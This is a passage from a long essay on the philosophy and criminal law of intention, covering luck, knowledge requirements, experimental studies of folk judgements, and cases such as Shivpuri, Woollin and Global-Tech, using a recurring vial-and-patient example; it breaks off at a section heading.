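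Goldstein admits that very difficult actions are a problem for his theory of tendencies. The attendant may look for means in every possible case and never reconsider, but will cure the patient in only about 5% of cases. If the three tendencies have equal weight, the degree of intention is (0.05 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.68, which is below a threshold of 0.8. Goldstein suggests counting how often the agent tries instead of how often it succeeds. That would raise the degree to 1, though he notes that it would complicate his argument for the laws of probability.

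Ordinary speech is little help when the odds are this low, since people say that a lottery buyer hopes to win but that a surgeon attempting a desperate operation intends to save the patient. It is safer to ask how the 5% chance of a cure affected the choice. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, giving the vial has an expected utility of 0.05 and withholding it has an expected utility of 0. The chance of a cure is the attendant's whole reason for giving the vial, and an attendant who learned that it certainly held poison would not give it. An agent intends an outcome when its expected occurrence is part of why the agent acted, and "expected" here has to cover any chance that the agent took into account, however small. By that standard, the attendant intends the cure, and a poisoner whose dose has a 5% chance of killing intends the death. Grice could still say that the poisoner was only trying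 to kill, but the poisoner gave the dose because it might kill.

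## Success by luck and the control an uncertain agent has

Suppose the vial labelled "poison" holds medicine, and the patient recovers. The attendant intended a cure and got one, but it is much less clear that the attendant cured the patient *intentionally*, because the chance of a cure was 0.05 and the attendant could do nothing to improve it. Whether an agent caused an outcome intentionally depends on how the outcome came about, as well as on why the agent acted.

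### Reaching the goal by the wrong route

The philosopher Kearl describes a tradition in which an act is intentional when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it "in the right way". That qualification rules out cases like one from Fred Adams and Alfred Mele, which Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) retell in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*. A philosopher intends to knock over his glass to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and hits the glass. It falls because he intended it to fall, but he did not knock it over intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation, meaning that a disturbance makes events depart from the agent's plan but they still produce the intended result.

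The disturbance can also occur outside the agent. *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action* (Pavese, 2020) discusses John Gibbons's example of Bobby, who plants a bomb in his uncle's house and presses the button on a remote control. A satellite designed to prevent bombings intercepts the transmission and sends the uncle a warning, whose frequency happens to set off the bomb. Bobby kills his uncle, as he intended to, but he does not kill him intentionally.

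An agent can bring about an outcome intentionally without foreseeing every step that leads to it. Bobby didn't know how remote controls work, but if his signal had gone straight to the bomb, his ignorance would not have made the killing less intentional. The attendant likewise doesn't know how the medicine acts on the body. Bobby's case is deviant because the mechanism he relied on failed and a coincidence brought about the death instead.

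### Success by pure chance

A burglar who guesses a four-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. If the guess is right, the safe opens in just the way the burglar planned, but few people would say that the burglar entered the correct code intentionally. Pavese gives the example of Cindy, who wrongly but reasonably believes that someone has rigged a lottery in her favour. She buys the ticket she is handed and it wins. She intended to win and expected to, but she didn't win intentionally.

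Low odds can't fully explain why people are reluctant to say that anyone rolled a six intentionally. A fair die lands on six one time in six, and Pavese accepts that a batter who succeeds only once in twenty attempts may do so intentionally on that occasion.

People are less reluctant to say that someone intentionally won a game by rolling a six than that they intentionally rolled the six, although the two events are equally likely. Pavese's *Factive Mindreading in the Folk Psychology of Action* reports an experiment on this puzzle that she ran with Paul Henne. In one story, Jane is on a game show and knows there is a car behind door three. She presses a button that opens one of ten doors at random, and door three opens. The 843 participants rated statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree). Across the stories, average agreement that the agent had intentionally achieved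 the end, such as winning the car, was −11, compared with −28 for the means, such as opening door three. Average agreement that the agent knew how to achieve the end was 13, compared with −28 for the means.

In a second version, the button always opened door three, but Jane didn't know this. The same differences appeared, so a reliable mechanism did not remove them when the agent didn't know it was reliable. Pavese concludes that judgements about what an agent knows how to do explain judgements about what the agent did intentionally.

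### The knowledge requirement

Anscombe held that people don't have to watch themselves to know what they are intentionally doing. For example, someone can write "I am a fool" on a blackboard with their eyes shut and know what they are writing. She called this practical knowledge and described it as "the cause of what it understands". Unlike ordinary knowledge, which has to fit facts that are already there, practical knowledge helps to make the action what it is.

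In 2021, Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese proposed a modern version, in which agents who do something intentionally always know that they are doing it, and know this because they know how to do it. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, argues that a knowledge requirement explains why luck makes a success unintentional. Epistemologists widely agree that a belief true by luck is not knowledge, even if the believer has good reasons for it. Bobby's belief that the button would set off the bomb was true by luck, as was Cindy's belief that her ticket would win. Their lack of knowledge explains why both successes were unintentional, whereas deviant causation explains only Bobby's.

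Pavese adds the case of Daniel, who has instructions to stop at any barn on a road that, unknown to him, is lined with fake ones. He passes the first because it offers too little shade and stops at the second, which is the only real barn. He could easily have stopped at a fake, so on her view he didn't know the second building was a barn and didn't intentionally stop at one. This verdict is less secure than the other two, because some epistemologists think Daniel did know it was.

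Davidson's carbon copier is a problem for the requirement because he doubts that he is making ten copies. In *Success and Knowledge in action*, Kneer defends Anscombe against this case and a second problem. A swimmer halfway across the Channel cannot yet know that she is swimming across it, because it is not yet a fact that she will reach the other side. Kneer's solution is to attribute the knowledge afterwards. If Frank predicts sunshine on good grounds and the next day is sunny, people will say that he knew it would be. Similarly, a swimmer who reaches the other side can count as having known that she was swimming across.

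In the copier case, Kneer treats reliability as more important than confidence. A nervous examinee who reliably gives the right answer can know it while feeling unsure, and a copier who reliably makes ten copies can know that he is making them despite his doubts. This works for agents who underrate themselves, but it doesn't help when the doubts are accurate, as with an attendant who has a 5% chance of success.

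### Knowing only the odds

Pavese's weaker version of the requirement is meant for agents with accurate doubts. It relies on Sarah Moss's view that a credence can amount to knowledge. On this version, someone who does something intentionally must know of some means that using it makes success likely enough, and how likely is enough depends on the task. For example, an expert archer hits a target on a day when a gust could easily have diverted the arrow. He didn't know that he would hit it, but he knew that shooting in this way was likely enough to succeed in normal conditions.

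The weaker version also avoids giving too much weight to small differences in confidence. Suppose two equally good basketball players have the same evidence and both score, but only one fully believed she would. It would be strange to say that only she scored intentionally, since both can know that they had a good enough chance.

Pavese herself worries that knowing that success is likely may explain why it was likely, but not why it happened. Another difficulty is deciding how likely success must be. If one chance in twenty is enough for a batter, one in six should be enough for someone rolling a die, who knows the odds exactly. Pavese can reply that the condition is only necessary, so meeting it does not make the roll intentional. But then something other than missing knowledge must explain why the roll isn't intentional.

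### A batter who usually fails

Shepherd and Carter (2023) argue in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* that control can make an action intentional without knowledge. They use "control" to mean what an agent gains by coordinating its capacities, often through practice and planning, in a way that reduces the role of luck.

Shepherd and Carter's main example is the baseball player Albert Pujols. To get a base hit, a batter must hit the ball into the field and reach first base before the defenders can stop him. In 2003 Pujols did this in 35.9% of his official attempts, against a league average of 26.3%. On one such occasion he sees the pitch clearly, swings with great skill, believes he is getting a hit, and gets one. Shepherd and Carter judge that he gets the hit intentionally, but that he doesn't know he is getting one as he swings, because he fails too often. They suggest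 that a way of forming beliefs must be right closer to 90% of the time to yield knowledge. An agent can therefore succeed intentionally even when they fail in similar circumstances too often to know that they are succeeding.

Among defenders of the knowledge requirement, Michael Thompson has compared the carbon copier to someone buying a lottery ticket, and Will Small has compared him to an untrained runner attempting a four-minute mile. Neither comparison fits Pujols, whose results over a whole season are much better than those of other professionals. Shepherd and Carter point out that everyday life is full of similar cases, such as cracking an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl.

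The best reply available is Pavese's weaker requirement, since Pujols surely knows that his swing gives him a decent chance. Shepherd and Carter answer with two basketball players who misjudge their odds. Ticha has a 50% chance of making a shot but believes it is about 25%. Marcus makes about 35% of his shots but is convinced each time that the ball is going in. Shepherd and Carter hold that both players sometimes score intentionally despite these false beliefs.

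Pavese has an answer to the first case. If "sufficiently likely" can mean one chance in twenty, Ticha can know that her chance is sufficient while underestimating it. Marcus's case is harder to explain. His belief implies that his chance is sufficient, which is true, but he would presumably be just as certain if he made one shot in a hundred. Such confidence is a poor basis for knowledge, but it doesn't make him less skilled.

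A defender of the knowledge requirement could weaken it further, so that agents need only know what they are doing under *some* description. Pujols certainly knows that he is swinging a bat. Shepherd and Carter leave this option open but regard it as a significant concession, because agents would no longer need to know that they are doing the very thing they do intentionally.

### What people say about knowledge and luck

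Both sides appeal to intuitions about cases, so researchers have asked non-philosophers about them. In *Intentional action without knowledge*, Vekony, Mele and Rose (2020) ran two studies, each with 250 adults in the United States. Each participant read one of five stories and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The first study was about skill. In one story, Andy, who makes 92% of his free throws, takes a shot in a gym. As the ball leaves his hands, lightning cuts the power and thunder drowns out every other sound, so he can't tell that the ball went in. Across the five stories, participants mostly denied that the agent knew he was succeeding (mean 2.38) or was aware of it (2.20), but tended to agree that he succeeded intentionally (5.06). In a story about miniature golf, though, the mean for intentional success was 4.40, which was not reliably above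 the midpoint of 4.

The second study was about habits, such as locking the front door while thinking about something else. The mean ratings were 3.32 for knowledge, 3.05 for awareness and 4.88 for intentional action. Many participants seem to have doubted that the agent was as unaware as described. When Vekony and colleagues kept only the 133 participants who clearly denied both knowledge and awareness, the mean for intentional action fell to 4.38, still slightly above the midpoint.

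These results also count against Kneer's proposal as an account of ordinary judgement. Participants knew that Andy's shot had gone in and that he was highly reliable, but few said, looking back, that he had known he was sinking it. The wording may have influenced them, because the story describes Andy as "completely unaware" of the result.

Pavese and colleagues varied whether the agent's belief was true by luck. In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He thinks it was Ed and writes to an address he remembers as Ed's. In fact Susan got the promotion, and the address is hers. In the control version, Alvin correctly believes that Susan was promoted and that the address is hers. Other studies used a lottery that Alvin wants to lose, a desert guide who follows a mirage and happens to find water, and a spy who must send a signal at exactly 4pm and relies on a clock that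 stopped at 4pm the day before. Participants again answered on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Story | Participants | Agent knows (control / lucky) | Agent acted intentionally (control / lucky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 33 / −14 | 43 / −10 |
| Losing a lottery | 157 | 42 / 15 | 44 / 2 |
| Mirage | 159 | 9 / −26 | 28 / −11 |
| Stopped clock | 157 | 40 / −12 | 44 / 14 |
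| Stopped clock, reworded | 158 | 41 / −13 | 46 / 12 |

Luck lowered both ratings in every study. Pavese and colleagues also estimated how much of the drop in "intentionally" ratings was mediated by participants' answers about knowledge and know-how. After they adjusted for those answers, about 40 of the 53 points remained in the first study, but only 11 of 42 remained in the lottery study. The analysis cannot show which judgement came first, because each participant answered all the questions about the same story in one sitting.

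Vekony and colleagues found that people attribute intentional action without knowledge, while Pavese and colleagues found that people attribute it less when knowledge is missing. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the wording of the questions. Vekony and colleagues asked whether Andy knew *that he was sinking the shot*, while Pavese and colleagues asked about a fact on which the agent's plan depended, such as whose address it was. Pavese points out that participants may well have thought Andy knew how he was standing, aiming and throwing. The results are therefore compatible if intentional action requires knowledge of one's means but not of one's success. They still count against the stronger condition that Beddor and Pavese proposed in 2021.

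Wording doesn't remove the whole problem. In both clock studies, participants on average denied that the spy knew the time but leaned towards saying that she sent the signal at 4pm intentionally. Some of the drops may also have other causes. The lucky versions of the lottery, mirage and clock stories state that the agent succeeded by luck, which encourages readers to answer "not intentionally". The email story doesn't, but readers can take "Alvin intentionally emailed the person who got the promotion" to mean "Alvin intentionally emailed Susan", which is plainly false.

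### Control when the agent sees only part of the situation

Gibbons held that control requires a connection between the agent and the facts, and that knowledge is an essential part of that connection. The connection seems necessary, but it can give some control even when it is too weak for knowledge. An agent that sees only part of its situation has control over an outcome when its options differ in how likely they make the outcome and the signals it receives guide it towards the better options.

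This explains the chance cases without requiring a minimum probability of success. In a fair lottery with a million numbers, Alvin is almost certain to lose, but every number he could pick is equally likely to lose, so he has no control over the result. In the control version, he has been tipped off about which number is fixed to win, so he can avoid it. The burglar's options differ because only one code opens the safe, but the burglar can't tell which. The spy's options differ too, but her stopped clock would have shown 4pm whenever she looked. A batter with one chance in twenty of succeeding still adjusts his swing to the pitch, while someone rolling a fair die has no similar way to influence the result.

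In the original vial problem, following the label instead of always giving the vial raises survival by 15 percentage points, and seeing the contents would add only 5 more. The label therefore gives the attendant most of the control that seeing the contents would, although the attendant is never certain what any vial holds. Similarly, Andy could see the basket for as long as he could affect the ball, so the darkness kept him from knowing the result but did not reduce his control over it. A referee suggested to Pavese a version in which the lights go out just before Andy releases the ball. That would also take away some of his control, and people might then be less willing to call the shot intentional.

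The clearest example of control without knowledge is one from Yuri Cath that Pavese discusses. Bob learns to fly from an impostor who means to teach him nonsense but, through incompetence, gives him exactly the right instructions. Cath thinks Bob can fly a plane intentionally. Pavese denies it, because Bob's beliefs about how to fly are true by luck and his success is therefore not under his control. Cath seems to be right about control. Bob was lucky in how he was taught, but once in the air he would respond to the plane as well as any properly trained pilot.

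An assessor can infer an agent's aim from its subjective model, but whether the agent had control depends on the objective model, because a signal can guide an agent only if it is connected to the facts. The attendant with the last vial would have given it regardless of the label, and the patient recovered because of a labelling error that the attendant could not detect, so the cure was mostly luck. A surgeon who has the same 5% chance of success but responds to each complication as it appears has a much better claim to have saved the patient intentionally.

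## Outcomes brought about by mistake or at a known risk

An agent can bring about something it never intended through false belief as well as bad luck. Oedipus killed a stranger in a quarrel on the road and later married the queen of Thebes, not knowing that the stranger was his father and the queen was his mother. He intended to marry the queen, but it does not follow that he intended to marry his mother, even though marrying the queen and marrying his mother were the same act.

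### The same outcome under different descriptions

Most statements stay true when the same thing is described differently. If Oedipus stood beside the queen, he stood beside his mother, whatever he believed about her. Statements about what someone intends often don't, because they report the outcome as the agent pictured it. Philosophers therefore say that people intend an outcome *under a description*. Oedipus did not intend the wedding under the description "marrying my mother", because he didn't believe that the description applied. An agent can also know that a description applies and still not intend the outcome under it. Oedipus presumably knew that he was marrying a woman older than himself, but if her age was no part of why he married her, he did not intend to marry an older woman as such.

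An attendant who unknowingly gives a patient poison from a vial labelled "medicine" intends the patient to swallow the liquid, but not to swallow poison.

One check is to imagine telling the agent the missing fact. Oedipus would have called off the wedding and the attendant would have put the vial back, so Oedipus did not intend to marry his mother and the attendant did not intend to poison the patient. But if an agent would have gone ahead anyway, that does not show that the agent intended the outcome. An attendant paid a bonus for every vial used might hand over the vial even after learning that it holds poison. That would show indifference to the patient, but not that the attendant had been trying to poison anyone.

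### Harmless powder

In the reverse case, an attendant who wants a patient dead stirs white powder into the patient's tea, believing it to be poison. The powder is sugar, and the patient is unharmed. The attendant used it because, in the attendant's subjective model, it would kill the patient. The intended outcome is therefore death, just as it would have been if the powder had been poison. Lawyers have found it much harder to agree on whether such an attendant commits a crime.

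*Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986), decided by the House of Lords, then England's highest court, concerned a man who had made this kind of mistake about drugs. While Shivpuri was visiting India, a man named Desai offered him £1,000 to receive a suitcase in England and pass on the packages inside. Officers arrested Shivpuri outside a London station with one of the packages in his bag. He told them he believed it held heroin or cannabis, but laboratory analysis showed that the powder was snuff or something similar.

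The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 makes it an offence to do something "more than merely preparatory" to a crime with intent to commit it. Under the Act, someone can be guilty even if the facts make the crime impossible, and courts must judge the intent as if the facts had been as the person believed. The plain wording covers Shivpuri. But a year before his case, in *Anderton v. Ryan*, the same court had acquitted a woman who bought a video recorder she wrongly believed was stolen. The majority reasoned that only her mind was guilty, because her purchase was "objectively innocent".

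Lord Bridge had helped to write that decision, and in *Shivpuri* he took it apart. His argument runs as follows:

1. An attempt that fails has, by definition, not produced the crime.
2. Without the agent's intent, therefore, the criminal law would have no objection to the act.
3. This is as true of ordinary failed attempts as of impossible ones. Someone who puts a hand into a stranger's pocket commits attempted theft if he means to steal, whether or not the pocket is empty, and does nothing criminal if he doesn't.
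4. "Objective innocence" therefore cannot separate impossible attempts from the rest.

He gave the example of a man who stabs a bolster on a bed. The man is attempting murder if he believes the bolster is his enemy, but he is only damaging his own bedding if he knows what it is. The court upheld Shivpuri's conviction and overruled its earlier decision.

The opposing argument relies on examples in which conviction seems absurd. A man takes an umbrella from a stand, meaning to steal it, but it is his own. An art dealer sells a genuine Picasso that he believes is fake. In 1980 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, admitted that the umbrella thief would in theory be guilty, but expected that nobody would ever prosecute him. It said the same about people who buy goods they wrongly believe are stolen, and the prosecution of Mrs Ryan soon proved that expectation wrong.

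These examples are good reasons for restraint in punishing people, but they don't cast doubt on what those people intended. The umbrella thief meant to deprive someone else of an umbrella. Proof is the more troubling problem, because when an act does no harm and looks normal, an assessor has little to go on except what the agent says. Shivpuri confessed to customs officers, then claimed at his trial that he had tested the powder and found it harmless. The jury had to decide which account to believe, and the fact that the powder was snuff didn't help them, since it didn't show what he had believed.

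Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute wrote for US states to adopt, courts judge an attempt by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. They can also reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, when the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the defendant was a danger to the public. An obvious example is someone who sticks pins into a doll to kill a neighbour. This seems the right way to handle such cases, because the court can still find that the person intended to kill and consider separately how dangerous they are.

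### What the buyer believed and what she wanted

Lord Hailsham agreed with the result in *Shivpuri* but thought that the court could have reached it without abandoning *Anderton v. Ryan*. In his view, Mrs Ryan's only intention was to buy a particular recorder cheaply, and her belief that it was stolen was "not an intention at all". Shivpuri's sole intention, by contrast, was to get goods past customs, and the £1,000 was his motive.

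An agent can indeed believe that an outcome will have some feature without acting because of that feature, but it is doubtful that this separates the two defendants. If Desai had offered the same £1,000 for delivering snuff, Shivpuri would probably have been at least as happy to take it, just as Mrs Ryan would have been happy with an honest bargain. One could answer that nobody pays £1,000 for delivering snuff, so smuggling was Shivpuri's means of earning the money. But Mrs Ryan could equally have thought that the recorder was cheap only because someone had stolen it. Lord Bridge doubted that a jury could ever tell a "dominant" intention from an incidental belief. He also pointed out that if the recorder had really been stolen, and Mrs Ryan had known it, wanting it only because it was cheap would have been no defence. The offence of handling stolen goods depends on what the buyer knows or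 believes about the goods, and she need not want them to be stolen.

The appeal also raised the question of how precisely the agent must have identified the goods in their own mind. Lord Bridge counted about a hundred drugs in the most serious legal class, and thought that an educated layman would know the names of only a handful. The House of Lords accepted that defendants who actually smuggle drugs need to know only that the goods are prohibited, since the class can be determined from the drugs themselves. When the goods are only snuff and the whole case rests on a mistaken belief, the seriousness of the attempted crime has to depend on what the defendant believed the goods were. Lord Bridge accepted that the trial judge had been slightly wrong to tell the jury that belief in "some other prohibited drug" was enough. The error made no difference to Shivpuri, because he had only ever mentioned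 heroin and cannabis.

### Four grades of fault

Agents also cause harm while knowing, more or less accurately, how likely it is. Criminal lawyers sort these cases into grades. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) lists the Model Penal Code's four grades as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) ranks three for England and Wales: intention, recklessness and negligence.

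The example of the attendant with the bonus can illustrate most of the grades. Suppose the patients will recover without treatment, so nobody has a medical reason to give them anything.

| Grade | Was the harm an end or a means? | Probability the agent assigned to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | yes | any chance the agent took into account | An heir gives a vial with a 5% chance of holding poison, hoping that it does |
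| Knowledge | no | practically certain | The attendant gives a vial known to hold poison, to earn the bonus |
| Recklessness | no | a substantial risk, with no good reason to run it | The attendant gives an unlabelled vial, to earn the bonus |
| Negligence | no | none, though the agent should have seen the risk | The attendant gives a vial without noticing that it has a label |

Purpose depends on what the agent wanted, while the other three grades differ in what the agent believed or failed to believe. The grades therefore do not form a single scale of probability, and the heir with a 5% chance of killing ranks above the attendant who is sure that the patient will die.

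Recklessness also depends on the alternatives. The attendant in the original problem knowingly ran a 0.1 risk of killing the patient by giving the vial labelled "medicine", but this wasn't reckless, because withholding it carried a 0.6 risk of death. The Law Commission proposes a category of reckless manslaughter that would take such circumstances into account. It would cover people who caused a death, were aware of a risk of death or serious injury, and took that risk unreasonably "having regard to the circumstances as they knew or believed them to be". The consultation on this proposal closed in September 2026, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in 2028.

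### Virtual certainty

Knowledge, in the sense of practical certainty, is the hardest grade to classify. The usual example, which Ashton takes from the Law Commission, is an aircraft owner who puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner does not want the passengers to die but is virtually certain that they will if the bomb explodes. Most people would call this murder, even though the deaths are a side effect, since the insurance pays out for the loss of the plane. Ashton remarks that without some rule for such cases, anyone accused of a crime could claim that the harm was only a side effect of something else. Oblique intent, the category for side effects that the agent foresaw as practically certain, is meant to prevent this defence.

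English judges took decades to settle how certain the agent must be of the outcome. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to her rival's house and killed the children inside. Three of the five judges upheld her conviction for murder, but one required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third only as a serious risk. The House of Lords adopted a stricter test in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to kill or seriously injure his son. The jury convicted him of murder after the trial judge told them they could do so if Woollin had realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.

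The House of Lords replaced this conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that talk of a substantial risk had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. When a defendant did not act in order to kill or seriously injure, a jury may find the intention needed for murder only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated this. In a 2004 judgment, the Court of Appeal described this direction as a way of filling a gap in rare cases.

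The test combines the objective model with the subjective one. Suppose the attendant with the bonus hands over a vial, firmly believing that it holds a deadly poison. It actually holds a drug that kills only one person in fifty, but it kills the patient. The attendant was as certain of the death as the aircraft owner was, but the death was not in fact a virtual certainty, so the *Woollin* direction does not cover the case. This may be a sensible limit on murder, but the attendant's state of mind is the same whatever the vial contains.

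The strict threshold can also spare some very bad people a murder conviction. Lord Steyn acknowledged that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may escape one, because the terrorist did not foresee that death as virtually certain. He thought this acceptable, since manslaughter can also bring a life sentence.

### Why expecting an outcome is not aiming at it

Lord Steyn summed up the rule by saying that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". Lawyers have disagreed about whether that is right. *Woollin: more on foresight and all that* sets out its author's earlier reading of *Moloney* (1985), which was that foresight is normally just evidence of intention, except for results that the defendant thought morally certain. In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge gave the example of a man who escapes his pursuers by boarding a plane that he knows is going to Manchester.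 He held that the man clearly intends to travel to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be.

The man's arrival in Manchester explains nothing about his choice, though it is natural to say he intended to travel there, because "travelling to Manchester" describes the journey he chose as his escape. He would have boarded a plane to Glasgow just as readily, and if his own plane turned back to another safe airport, he would not look for another way to reach Manchester. Similarly, if every passenger on the bombed aircraft somehow survived, the owner would still collect the insurance and would have no reason to go after them, whereas an heir whose victim survived would have a reason to try again. This difference matters for predicting what an agent will do next, however similar the two killers are in guilt.

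An agent can aim at one outcome while expecting the opposite, like the attendant who gave the last vial, labelled "poison", in the hope of a cure. Worse odds do not change the aim. If the vial had only one chance in a million of holding medicine, and the patient were certain to die without it, a desperate attendant might still try it. On Lord Steyn's summary, this attendant intends to kill the patient, although the patient's death would defeat the only purpose of giving the vial. It is better to treat near-certainty as something from which a jury *may* find intention. The wording of the direction allows this, since it specifies when jurors are not entitled to find intention but never requires them to find it.

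A draft clause from the Law Commission, which Ashton quotes, handles both cases better. Under this clause, a side effect also counts as intended if the person knows that achieving the actual purpose would normally bring it about too. Ashton imagines that the aircraft owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The overall chance that the passengers die is then also 1.5%, far below any threshold for virtual certainty. But in the cases where the owner succeeds and collects the insurance, the bomb has gone off and everyone is dead, so the chance of death *given success* is 100%. For the desperate attendant, the chance that the patient dies given that the cure works is zero. The clause therefore catches the owner, whose plan could not succeed without the deaths, and clears the attendant. (Ashton turns this idea into a formal definition based on a causal model.)

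Even so, the clause describes harm that the agent was prepared to let others suffer. That willingness is a good reason for severe punishment, but it doesn't make the deaths part of why the owner planted the bomb.

### Ignorance that the agent chose

All these tests take the agent's beliefs as given, but an agent can arrange not to find something out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company that had copied a French firm's deep fryer. Pentalpha had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually carry no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check that its own design infringed no US patents, but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He didn't find the French firm's patent. Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent.

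Eight of the nine justices held that wilful blindness was enough. They required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. These two requirements separate wilful blindness from recklessness, in which a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, in which a person should have known of the risk but didn't.

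The vial example shows how close this can be to knowledge. Suppose a colleague has told the attendant with the bonus that nine in ten vials in today's batch hold poison, and labels are still right 90% of the time. Before reading the label, the attendant has a credence of 0.9 that the vial holds poison. The label has an 82% chance of reading "poison", which would raise that credence to about 0.99, and an 18% chance of reading "medicine", which would lower it to 0.5. The attendant covers the label with tape and gives the vial.

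Justice Alito, writing for the majority, gave the traditional reason for treating such a person as knowing, which is that people who shield themselves from clear evidence are just as culpable as those who have it. Some courts have gone further and said that anyone who knows enough to avoid the proof in effect knows the fact. There is also a practical argument that, if ignorance were a complete defence, the attendant could escape liability just by using a roll of tape.

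Justice Kennedy, the one dissenter, answered that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. Someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge. A defence lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying may be less guilty than one who knowingly presents the lie, perhaps depending on the reasons for staying ignorant. Kennedy thought the doctrine was unnecessary in any case, because efforts to avoid evidence are often good evidence of what a person already believed.

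Kennedy's approach describes the agent's mind more accurately. The attendant's credence is 0.9 both before and after applying the tape, and calling it knowledge hides that fact. Alito's argument is persuasive about what the attendant deserves. Neither shows that the attendant aimed at the death. Even if the attendant had fully known that the vial held poison, the death would have been a foreseen side effect of earning the bonus, so a substitute for knowledge cannot show that it was the aim.

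Avoiding the information is itself an action with an aim, however, and an assessor can learn a good deal from it. Anyone trying to protect the patient would want to read the label, because reading it takes no effort and might improve the choice. An attendant who covers it might have been willing to give the vial whatever the label said, and used the tape only to deceive a later investigator. Alito reached a similar conclusion about Pentalpha's president, and could not "fathom" why he had kept the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge afterwards. Or the attendant might have covered the label because reading "poison" would have made him feel obliged to stop. Both explanations are strong evidence that the attendant was not trying to help. An agent that reads the warning and gives it too little weight is different, because it has not tried to stay ignorant and may just have reasoned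 badly.

### The belief the agent ought to have had

To assess blame for negligence, one needs probabilities that the agent never held. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives two examples. A driver who has had several bottles of beer sincerely thinks that an accident is unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. A doctor sincerely believes that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition, because he was too lazy to read the warnings, and the patient dies. Both did something fairly safe according to their own probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had, and would have had if he had read the literature. They also set aside the driver's own estimate of the risk.

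In their definition, the blame for choosing action *a* over an alternative *a′*, when a bad outcome results, starts from the difference that the choice made to the outcome's probability:

δ = max(0, P(outcome | *a*) − P(outcome | *a′*))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have left the agent worse off, so nobody is fully to blame for refusing to die to save someone else. The assessor can use whichever probabilities seem most appropriate.

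In a variant of the original case, the patient still dies with probability 0.6 if untreated, but a notice on the cabinet warns that someone has swapped the labels on this batch, and the attendant does not bother to read it. By the attendant's own credences, giving the vial labelled "medicine" carries a 0.1 risk of death, so δ = max(0, 0.1 − 0.6) = 0 and there is no blame. Anyone who had read the notice would have put the risk at 0.9, which gives δ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Since withholding the vial has zero cost for the attendant, the degree of blame is also 0.3. This seems right, because the attendant could easily have read the notice.

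The same substitution gives the wrong answer when used to judge intention. Under the probabilities the attendant should have had, the patient had a 0.1 chance of survival if given the vial and a 0.4 chance if not. An assessor using these figures would have to conclude that the attendant either wanted the patient to die or handed over the vial by accident. In fact, the attendant was careless but was trying to cure the patient.

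The substitution works for blame because blame compares the agent with a standard, and people can fall below a standard without noticing. But an intention helps explain what the agent did, and a belief the agent did not have cannot have moved it to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore switch standards when they define which outcomes an agent intends, weighting each possible situation by the probability that the agent itself assigns to it.

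In *Director of Public Prosecutions v. Smith* (1961), a man trying to escape arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The English court ruled that Smith must be taken to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen, and so convicted him of murder without requiring that he had foreseen it himself. The ruling drew severe criticism, and Parliament reversed its effect in 1967. Since then, as Lord Steyn put it in *Woollin*, the question has been what was in the mind of the accused. Under the 2026 proposals, reckless manslaughter would depend on the risk the defendant was aware of, while gross negligence manslaughter would depend on whether a serious and obvious risk of death was reasonably foreseeable.

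What a reasonable person would have believed is still useful evidence of what the agent actually believed. If the notice on the cabinet was a metre wide and the attendant walked past it every day, it is hard to believe that the attendant never read it. But the assessor has to drop this inference if other evidence shows that the attendant missed the notice.

### Experiments that separate belief from outcome

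In everyday life, people who expect to do harm usually do it, so it is hard to tell whether an onlooker is reacting to the expectation or to the harm. Psychologists separate the two by writing four versions of one story, varying whether the agent believes an act is harmful and whether it actually is. In one story that Liane Young and colleagues used in 2007, a visitor to a chemical plant puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and the label on its container leads her to believe it is one or the other. Participants judged the failed poisoning more harshly than the accidental one, although the friend died only in the accidental one.

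As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report, Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that people judge how wrong an action is largely by the agent's state of mind, but that their judgements of whether the agent deserves punishment also depend on what the agent caused. Someone who says that the attendant with the mislabelled vial should be punished is therefore not necessarily saying that the attendant meant any harm. A researcher who wants to know what people think an agent was aiming at should not ask them about punishment.

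Criminal liability similarly depends on both aim and outcome. Under the Law Commission's proposals, someone who stabs a person in the hand, intending a serious injury, commits second-degree murder if the victim dies. If the victim survives, the attacker is not guilty of attempted first-degree murder, because that offence would require an intention to kill.

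## Definitions of intention built on the agent's own causal model

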